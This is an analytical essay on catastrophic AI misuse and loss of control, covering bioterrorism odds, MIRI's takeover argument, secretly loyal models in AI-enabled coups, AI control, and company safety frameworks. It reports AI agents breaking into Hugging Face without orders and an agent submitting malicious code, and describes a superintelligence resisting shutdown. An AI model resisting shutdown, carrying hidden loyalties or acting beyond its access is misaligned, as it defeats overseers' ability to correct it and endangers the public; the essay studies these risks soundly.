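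A hundredfold rise in ability may also be hard for a model to produce. Suppose a person must get past five separate obstacles and has a 1 in 10 chance at each, which gives 1 in 100,000 overall. A model that removes one obstacle raises this only to 1 in 10,000, but a model that improves the odds to 1 in 4 at every obstacle raises it to about 1 in 1,000. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If that increase applied to the project as a whole, the expected number of attacks would go from 0.001 a year to 0.002 or 0.003. If it applied separately to each of five steps, the chance of success would rise between 32-fold and 243-fold.

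The number of people with the motive is the hardest figure to check. A pool of 100 would-be killers, of whom 1 in 1,000 had the ability, would have produced the same 0.001 attacks a year as the pool of 10,000 in the table. If AI then gave the ability to 1 in 100 people in either pool, the small pool would produce 0.01 attacks a year and the large one would produce 1. The same past attack rate is therefore consistent with very different future rates, depending on the size of the pool. Amodei doesn't estimate that size, saying only that there are "potentially a large number of such people".

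Requests to chatbots give a rough indication of how many people might seek to misuse AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about making and using biological weapons and poisons after an update in the summer of 2025, according to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*. Mediafax's Romanian summary, *WSJ*, adds that it was unclear whether such requests were real attempts or tests of what the chatbots would do. Hundreds of users is a tiny number beside roughly 2.5 billion requests a day, but the argument requires only a few serious people.

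### Whether anyone would see it through

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely heard, is that people with the motive for an attack might not carry one out even if they had the ability. A biological attack is reasonably likely to infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience even with an AI guiding them.

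He adds that killers tend to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology explains the change. Gwern makes a similar case about terrorists in *Terrorism Is Not Effective*. Most are impulsive and prepare badly, and they pass over attacks that would be easier and deadlier. The most common death toll of a terrorist attack is close to zero. This behavior is hard to explain if their main goal is to kill as many people as possible.

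In the example, raising ability to 1 in 1,000 increases the number of able would-be attackers from one every ten years to about ten a year. If only 1 in 50 of the new ones keeps going, and the rare person who was already able behaves as before, the expected number of attacks is about 0.003 a year, instead of the 0.1 expected if all the new ones kept going. A hundredfold rise in ability would then only triple the number of attacks.

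Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". He says that motives can change for any reason or none, and that people have already used AI models in attacks, though not biological ones. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* describes a more recent case, in which police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he may have used AI to plan it. Amodei also points out that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will spend a great deal of time and effort, and that the wish to kill as many people as possible has to lead to a successful attack only once.

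The objection seems strong when applied to the disturbed loner, the person Amodei writes about most. A school shooting takes little preparation, so the number of school shooters is poor evidence of how many people would spend months on a biological weapon. The objection is much weaker against organized groups, some of which clearly do sustain such efforts. Aum kept trying for years after repeated failures. The Indian Express' *NIA files chargesheet in Gujarat Ricin bioterror plot* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that a doctor turned his home in Hyderabad into a secret laboratory to make the poison ricin, under the direction of a handler linked to ISIS. The article reports charges, not a conviction, and doesn't mention any use of AI.

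Amodei replies, correctly, that an attack only has to happen once, but that doesn't make one more likely. His better point is that small chances add up across millions of people and several years, although he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

The objection could also weaken over time. As AI agents do more of the work themselves, an attacker needs less patience. And if killers copy one another, a single well-publicized biological attack could lead others to use the same method. Even if neither happens, 0.003 attacks a year that each killed a million people would mean an average of 3,000 deaths a year.

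## Three arguments that the greater danger lies elsewhere

Many people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe don't consider bioterrorists the greatest danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, are more worried about loss of control. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their 2025 book argues that if someone builds an AI more capable than people, people will by default lose control of it.

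### An AI that nobody can use

MIRI's *The Problem* is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability, including science and war. It argues that a system can finish long, complicated tasks only if it keeps pushing toward a target and finds ways around whatever blocks it. The chess program Stockfish, for example, never eases off, and when an opponent blocks one plan it switches to another. A far more capable system of this kind would also try to get around a person who tried to shut it down or change its target.

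MIRI also thinks nobody knows how to choose an AI's goals. Engineers don't write the goals directly but train a network until its outward behavior looks right, and MIRI expects the resulting goals to be only rough stand-ins for the ones they wanted. Natural selection similarly gave people a taste for sugar and fat that once led them to good food and now leads them to junk food. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could kill people without hating them, because it would use the energy and matter they need to live and would have a reason to remove anyone who might build a rival. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

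If this is right, nobody can misuse a superintelligence, because it won't do what a bad actor wants either. MIRI writes that "you don't thereby 'have' an ASI; rather, the ASI has you" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A dictator who built one would die along with everyone else, and it wouldn't help for the "right" people to build it first.

Misuse also usually leaves survivors and a culprit. Prison can deter the next attacker, and governments can close off the method the last one used. MIRI expects no second chance with a superintelligence. Engineers normally get things working by failing and fixing the fault, but a system too weak to take over might behave well only because it would gain nothing by misbehaving, so its faults might not show. MIRI compares this to judging whether a man would abuse power by watching him play a board game when he knows he is being observed. In his review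 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions before the one attempt that counts.

Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, accepts that AI-enabled bioterrorism is a real issue but considers it secondary. He recalls a dinner at which people concerned about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that might exist within three years. Soares also argues that the two dangers need different remedies, because a filter that blocks questions about anthrax does nothing to stop a company from building a superintelligence.

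Some critics of Amodei's essay make the related complaint that his country of mercenaries wouldn't stay at the level of human geniuses for long, because its first project would be to build something smarter. Amodei's imagined AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed, while MIRI treats 10,000 times human speed as a minimum for a superintelligence.

Amodei replies that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and do not single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Yudkowsky has answered that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be as dangerous as one that wanted a single thing. Amodei thinks models could go wrong in many strange ways, some of them destructive, and he calls misalignment a real risk that is hard to fix, but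 he denies that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable.

A Lawfare review of the book finds its central thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The period before superhuman systems matters most for misuse, because a model doesn't have to be superhuman to help someone make a weapon, and today's models mostly follow their users' instructions. MIRI's reason for thinking misuse impossible applies only to systems far more capable than today's.

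We also can't safely assume that humanity would survive misuse. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, tries to estimate the risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.) The entry uses public forecasts on the website Metaculus, which gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within a five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if that happened. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI. Dividing by a 65% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 raises this to 26% if AGI does arrive. The entry then splits the 26% by cause and by whether humanity could recover.

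| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with no recovery | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Catastrophe with recovery | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

On these figures, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that loss of control is harder to survive, because humanity fails to recover from 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes and 36% of the others. But the other catastrophes are almost twice as likely, so the two kinds contribute about equally to the chance of permanent ruin.

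These figures are guesses, and the entry gives them as single numbers with no ranges. "Other causes" is also wider than misuse, since it includes a nuclear war that AI makes more likely without anyone planning it. MIRI would reject the inputs because the AI is aligned in 36% of the catastrophes in the entry's scenarios, and MIRI doubts that anyone could align a superintelligence with current methods. Still, the figures show that a danger can be harder to survive without being more dangerous overall.

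### Why obedience cuts both ways

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the argument over rogue AI distracts people from the basic danger, the power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it. He argues that people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He also says that much alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

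Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop that last point. They argue that a misaligned AGI might seize power because power helps with almost any goal, while an aligned one would give the people who control it a chance to dominate everyone else. Long plans, such as setting up a dictatorship, require a system that reliably follows orders, so one that nobody could steer would be of little use to a would-be dictator.

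Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think there is a trade-off between preventing AI takeover and preventing misuse, but not a strict dilemma. People always align an AI to somebody's goals, which could be those of its designers, its users or everyone. If an AI served the interests of every being that matters morally, nobody would be left out for it to harm. An AI might also stay fixed on what its owners want today, or it might keep following them as they change their minds. The second kind is safer against takeover but more useful to a bad actor, who can keep giving it new orders. Whether alignment work increases misuse in practice therefore depends on the methods used.

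The most common alignment methods train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, another AI gives much of the feedback. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but helpfulness and honesty also make it more useful to people who want to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without those two qualities would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to refuse anything. Training for harmlessness reduces the danger, but anyone with a copy of the weights can undo that training and keep the model helpful. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the 2022 paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

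In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern inside a network that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and strengthen it while the model runs. They could strengthen dishonesty in the same way. This requires access to the model's internals, which chatbot users don't have, so the risk comes mainly from the developer and from anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights.

Another common aim is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. This would prevent the resistance that MIRI fears. But a system that accepts any correction will also accept a new purpose from whoever takes control of it.

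Developers could try to build an agent with a lasting goal of refusing to be misused, and a very capable one might succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that developers can count on this. Training could make an agent good at following orders without making it good at resisting bad ones, and few customers want an assistant that resists them. Current agents are also particularly vulnerable because they give attackers more ways in than chatbots do. Making AI less agentic reduces the risk of takeover, but it removes any chance that the system itself would resist misuse.

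A few approaches may escape the trade-off. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behavior stable on unfamiliar inputs, including jailbreaks. It doesn't teach the model new goals, so it offers little that a bad actor could use. But a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in AI control, which means limiting the damage an untrusted model can do, whether or not its goals are good. They would like these methods to use more information about who is using which system and how. Limited goals would also help in principle, because a system with the goal "have fun tonight" has much less reason to gather power than one with the goal "maximize pleasure."

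They have the most confidence in governance. Slowing the race between companies, requiring outside experts to assess risks before release, making developers liable for harm and checking who rents large amounts of computing power should all reduce the danger of both misuse and loss of control. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it makes misuse easier but also keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

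Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they examine only a few techniques. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, which might still be worthwhile even if it always increased misuse. Their argument is more convincing as a description than as a criticism of safety researchers, because companies have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions and would do so even if nobody worried about takeover.

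### When the bad actor is powerful

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by an AI's own designers the most straightforward case. Amodei worries about the small groups discussed in the previous section, but he worries "likely substantially more so" about large, established actors who use AI to take or keep power.

Dictators depend on people to carry out their orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that police and soldiers can refuse an order, and that if a government antagonizes them too much, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated police and soldiers would weaken both checks. Amodei imagines swarms of armed drones, with one following every citizen. He also imagines propaganda from an AI companion that has known its user for years, and a system that reads all of a country's messages and lists everyone who disagrees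 with the government. Some of this might be legal even in a democracy. Amodei thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. Until now nobody could have sorted through that many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal.

A seizure of power could also start inside an army or a company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how an automated military could make coups easier for foreign enemies, for employees of the company that built it, or for politicians already in office. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new model before anyone outside the company has seen it. With the model's help, this group might be able to seize power without the many conspirators a traditional coup needs,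 any of whom might reveal the plot.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add in *AI-enabled coups* that someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve the public. Because a company can copy a model as often as it likes, a few compromised systems could produce a disloyal workforce. They consider the danger comparable in importance to an AI takeover but much more neglected.

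Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies fourth, though he finds it "somewhat awkward" to include them. The ranking suits the head of an American AI company that supplies US defense and intelligence agencies. He gives reasons for it, but the companies that build the models have the earliest access to them and the most skill in changing them, which could justify ranking them higher.

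In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin considers war the biggest threat. He rates a war that AI causes or worsens as highly severe and moderately plausible. He rates a worldwide totalitarian state as moderately to highly severe but low in plausibility, because such states are rare. "Decay", a gradual breakdown of society that includes terrorists obtaining AI-designed weapons, is the most plausible but usually less severe. He bases these ratings on what he calls initial intuition and judgment, and the researchers in the 2019 survey he built on reported a median confidence of only 2 out of 7.

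Martin's definition of misuse covers any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, including a war that begins because an automated warning system misreads a radar signal. If misuse required intent, that war would be an accident. A government that used AI to develop a new weapon and then fired it at cities would be committing misuse. Martin expects AI to contribute first to bioweapons and cyberattacks, then to drone armies and faster weapons research, and much later to weapons in orbit. A terrorist might manage the first two, but mostly only a state could develop the rest.

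The safeguards that developers use against lone attackers fail badly here, because the developer operates them. Suppose the head of an AI company wants its best model to help him rig an election. The model refuses, but his engineers can retrain it to comply. A classifier flags his request, but the company can exempt his account. An employee notices the pattern in the logs, but her report goes to him. Access limits don't stop him, because he already has access, and they prevent the public from having a comparable model.

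A government could get the same result by ordering the company to cooperate and keep quiet about it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a malevolent state could coerce designers in this way. Laws written for companies may not help much. California's act, for example, excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Protection therefore has to come from people the bad actor doesn't control. Amodei would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He fears that too few people might have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army, and suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. Companies could promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, but these promises would be worth little unless outsiders could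 check them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to cover misuse by an AI's designers, which would at least require companies to describe how their own staff might misuse it.

Nuclear deterrence and rivals' own AI might prevent anyone from taking over the world in this way. Amodei replies that a sufficiently capable AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that a country with a small lead could use its AI to build better AI and increase the lead. He adds that even if several powers balanced one another, each could oppress its own people. These replies show that the danger is possible, but not that it is likely.

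Coup plotters would also have to trust their AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because they couldn't easily use other people to keep the systems in check. A coup could then start as misuse and end as loss of control.

Protecting the public from small groups can also make powerful actors more dangerous. Martin describes governments that introduce surveillance to catch rogue users of dangerous AI and then keep extending it. Restricting the best models to a few trusted organizations poses a similar problem, because it gives those organizations abilities that nobody else has.

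### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all of these fears rest too heavily on what models can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. An AI laboratory can develop a new ability in months, but organizations then have to test it, reorganize their work around it and satisfy regulators. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

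They also distinguish intelligence from power, because an AI can affect the world only through the access that people give it, and people can limit that access, audit the system or switch it off. They expect AI's skill to be limited in some areas too, and predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, Amodei has less reason to fear AI propaganda, and MIRI has less reason to expect that a superintelligence could outmaneuver everyone.

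Their view of misuse follows from this. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that the model doesn't have. A thief preparing a scam email might ask one model to summarize an employee's public posts and another to write a friendly message. Neither request is harmful by itself, and only the thief knows how he will combine the results. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect refusals to remain unreliable however well developers train models to refuse. They think the main defenses have to come later in the attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff who check before they transfer money. This is consistent with NIST's point that controls on dangerous materials may matter more than the model.

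So they would rather make society resilient than keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that a model only three companies have is a single point of failure, and that defenders need good tools too. They partly agree on this with people who fear governments and companies more than lone attackers, but they expect less from the technology.

The reply is that these frictions don't affect everyone equally. A hospital has to wait for approval before using a new tool, while a criminal can start immediately, so slow adoption might hold back defenders more than attackers. Resilience is also better suited to frequent losses than to a single enormous one. A bank can learn from thousands of scams, but several engineered pandemics would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

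The events of July 2026 support both sides. The volunteer who spotted and refused malicious code from an agent in the UK test was doing the ordinary checking that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But OpenAI could have limited and monitored its agents more closely before they broke into Hugging Face, and it didn't. The argument that people can keep control over AI's access is much stronger if they use that control.

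### Points of fact that divide the views

One disagreement is about how far and how fast AI will improve. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that the fear of extinction depends on the belief that superintelligence is possible and may come soon. If progress stopped at the level of a good human expert, MIRI's argument would be much weaker, but the argument about small groups would hardly change, because an expert's help is all a terrorist would need. Martin's more distant weapons would presumably also become less likely.

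People also disagree about whether the most capable systems will follow instructions. Reliable obedience would reduce the risk of loss of control but increase the risk of misuse. A system that follows legitimate instructions and dependably refuses the rest would reduce both risks, at least until a designer changed what it refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think current methods can produce such a system, while Amodei thinks it is difficult but possible.

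The arguments about small groups and about dictators both depend on AI replacing other people. Aum Shinrikyo lacked the right specialists, and a president who plans a coup needs soldiers who will obey. If AI can do the work of specialists and soldiers, the terrorist and the president lose one of the main things that hold them back. Both arguments become much weaker if those people remain necessary.

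Even with a model that could replace the expert, an attacker would need materials, equipment and a way past existing defenses. These obstacles matter more in some fields than in others. Someone attacking a computer network may need little more than a computer, while someone making a pathogen also has to keep cells alive.

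## Why biology and cyber are singled out

AI companies can't test a model for every kind of misuse before release, so they choose a few. Most have chosen biological weapons, and many have added cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five conditions a danger must meet before the company tracks it. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", which means roughly that AI adds something to a danger people already faced. The harm must also either come at once or be impossible to undo. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists similar considerations behind the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, such as how fast a harm spreads and how hard it is to reverse.

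Five questions largely determine which kinds of deliberate misuse are most worrying. How bad could the worst case be? Do attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, or something else? How many people could try? Can defenders keep up? Has anyone already done it? The scores below are rough judgments, and "high" always means more cause for worry.

| | Worst-case harm | Share of the barrier that is knowledge | Number who could try | Difficulty of defense | Misuse already seen |
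|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: a contagious agent could kill millions | High: materials are fairly easy to get, though the work also takes practice | Medium: small groups now, perhaps lone novices later | High: a disease can outrun vaccines and treatment | Low: suspicious requests, but no known AI-aided attack |
| Chemical weapons | Medium: a gas doesn't pass from person to person | Medium: a trained person can follow a recipe but needs the ingredients | Medium: groups with money and a workshop | Medium: crews can seal off one site | Low: AI-generated designs in an experiment, but no known attack |
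| Nuclear weapons | High: one bomb could destroy a city | Low: attackers mainly lack uranium or plutonium | Low: a few states | Medium: missiles are hard to stop, but controls on fuel work | Low: no known case |
| Radiological weapons | Low: contamination and panic, probably few deaths | Low: the hard part is getting a radioactive source | Medium: any group that finds a source | Medium: detectors help, but cleanup is slow | Low: no known case |
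| Cyberattack | Medium: huge losses, and some deaths if hospitals or power fail | High: an attacker needs little besides a computer | High: states, criminals and individuals | Medium: defenders have the same tools but must install every fix | High: criminals and state hackers already use AI |
| Mass manipulation | Uncertain: it might keep a dictator in power, but its effect is hard to measure | Medium: AI can write the messages, but someone still needs an audience | High: anyone with online accounts | Medium: platforms can close accounts but can't undo beliefs | High: propagandists already use AI |
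| Autonomous weapons | High: a drone army could win a war or crush a population | Medium: AI can supply the software, but someone must build the drones | Low: mostly states | High: it may take a comparable army to stop one | Medium: armies use drones, mostly under human control |

### Why the others rank lower

A nuclear weapon could kill as many people as an epidemic, but a chatbot can't supply enriched uranium. AI adds to nuclear danger mostly through its effects on states. 80,000 Hours cites research from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggesting that AI could upset nuclear deterrence even before anyone deploys it, if one state believes its rival has gained an advantage. AI might also reduce the chance of false alarms like those of 1983 by detecting launches more reliably. Filtering a public chatbot would affect neither deterrence nor launch detection.

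The case for leaving out chemical weapons is less clear. They look technically easier than biological weapons, since Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with sarin after failing with bacteria. But the number of people a gas kills depends on how much of it the attackers can make and where they can release it, which is partly why the cult's subway attack killed far fewer people than an epidemic can.

Autonomous weapons need factories, so few private groups could build an army of them. Almost anyone can try propaganda, and many do, but researchers disagree about how well AI persuades people, and the damage usually builds up slowly enough for others to respond. Propaganda therefore fits badly with OpenAI's condition that a harm be sudden or irreversible.

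### Why Amodei puts biology above cyber

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei concentrates on biology partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and certainly not on the scale of a biological attack. The most extreme biological risk he describes is "mirror life". The molecules in living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove, and the enzymes that break them down fit only one version. An organism built from the opposite version might be indigestible to everything else, and in the worst case it could crowd out all other life. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks it would take a far more capable AI than any that existed in January to speed this up much, so mirror life is a worst case and doesn't indicate what a terrorist might do next year.

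Amodei's second reason is that defenders have a better chance in cyber than in biology. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require millions of people to organize quickly. Controls on materials are weak too. The United States doesn't require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

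A software company, by contrast, can find a flaw and repair it before anyone attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partner organizations in Project Glasswing used Anthropic's Claude Mythos models to search their own systems and found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and more than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or severe. This supports Amodei's hope that defense can keep up, since the defenders got to look first. But it also shows how much an attacker with a similar model could have found, and after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the repair and install it on every machine.

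80,000 Hours also puts biology first, and goes further than Amodei about cyber, judging that even the most damaging cyberattack wouldn't come close to causing extinction. Hackers would most likely endanger humanity as a whole through some other weapon, for example by triggering a nuclear launch or stealing the information needed to make a pathogen. On this view, keeping hackers out of laboratories and military networks is part of preventing biological and nuclear catastrophes.

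Both rankings assume that a catastrophe means millions of deaths or worse. California's threshold is much lower, and a costly attack on a payment system could meet it without killing anybody. Under that threshold, cyber arguably comes first, because far more people already attack computer networks than attempt biological weapons.

### After Claude Mythos Preview

Five months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ordered the dangers by when they would arrive, starting with cyber. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and shown that leading models pose real risks to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He believed that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be long after that.

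This is consistent with the January essay, since biology can be the worse danger and still come later. But his policy recommendation changed. He had favored laws that make companies disclose their tests, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and badly aimed rules might do more harm than good. Once the cyber risk was clear, he wanted binding rules like those for aircraft, with outside testers examining the most powerful models and the government able to block a release.

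Amodei runs the company that built Mythos Preview, so his warning about its power is also an advertisement for it. But others have reached similar judgments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off a release at the end of November to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Because a delay costs money, it is better evidence of real concern than an essay.

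The biological cases that companies have disclosed are much more ambiguous. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes one from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines, but it was suspicious because a military institute would carry it out.

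### What the official lists track

Companies set capability thresholds only for the dangers on their lists, and the lists overlap less than one might expect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. The policy's other two thresholds concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and AI that automates research.

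OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. The EU code, as Chin describes it, lists CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Amodei's June proposal would require testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

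| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattack | Manipulation | Loss of control or automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Both |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Automated research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| EU code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
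| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Both |

Only biology appears on all five as a form of misuse. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its chief executive wants the law to require testing for them. One likely reason is that the company's policy uses "catastrophic risk" only for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. In practice, Anthropic still blocks much hacking assistance for ordinary users and vets security professionals who need more.

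Chemical weapons usually appear on lists of AI misuse risks because biology does. The two require overlapping skills, and a tool that designs molecules can help with either. But Anthropic defines the harm at its second threshold as comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and it is hard to see how a chemical weapon could cause that much harm. Amodei's proposal leaves chemical weapons out.

Both companies have also narrowed their lists. As recently as March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold that also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked all four kinds of weapon as well as persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, still includes all three.

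That shorter list may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as Astra neared the critical cyber threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was making the change because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023.

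Every list puts misuse beside dangers that need no bad actor, partly because the same ability can lead to both. A model that can break into well-protected systems unaided would be useful to a criminal, but also dangerous if it acted without orders, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did. A company that lists "cybersecurity" may therefore be worried about misuse by its customers, about its own model, or both. Automated research is listed because it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

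### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

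For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments added no new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
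|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts estimated that practical, cost-effective safeguards would lower the chance of catastrophe to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 11% for power centralization. Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation with 22.1%.

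This supports treating weapons and cyberattacks as a leading danger, but it can't show whether biology or cyber should come first, because the study put both in a single category with autonomous weapons. An expert who imagined a $100 billion cyberattack and one who imagined a pandemic would have given points to the same category. That category also has no clear lead over power centralization, since their average severities are almost identical and the intervals overlap heavily.

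The percentages need more caution than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than most, and that 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths. The survey's last round ended before Mythos Preview appeared, so the experts might rate cyberattacks higher now.

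### What a focus on two categories leaves out

AI researchers in general don't put engineered viruses first. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which 1,345 of them rated their concern about various outcomes. Of these, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups making powerful tools and for authoritarian rulers controlling their people. The ratings don't separate how likely respondents thought an outcome was from how bad they thought it would be, and deepfakes may have come first because they were already widespread. Still, it is odd that OpenAI's list no longer includes persuasion when so many researchers worry about it.

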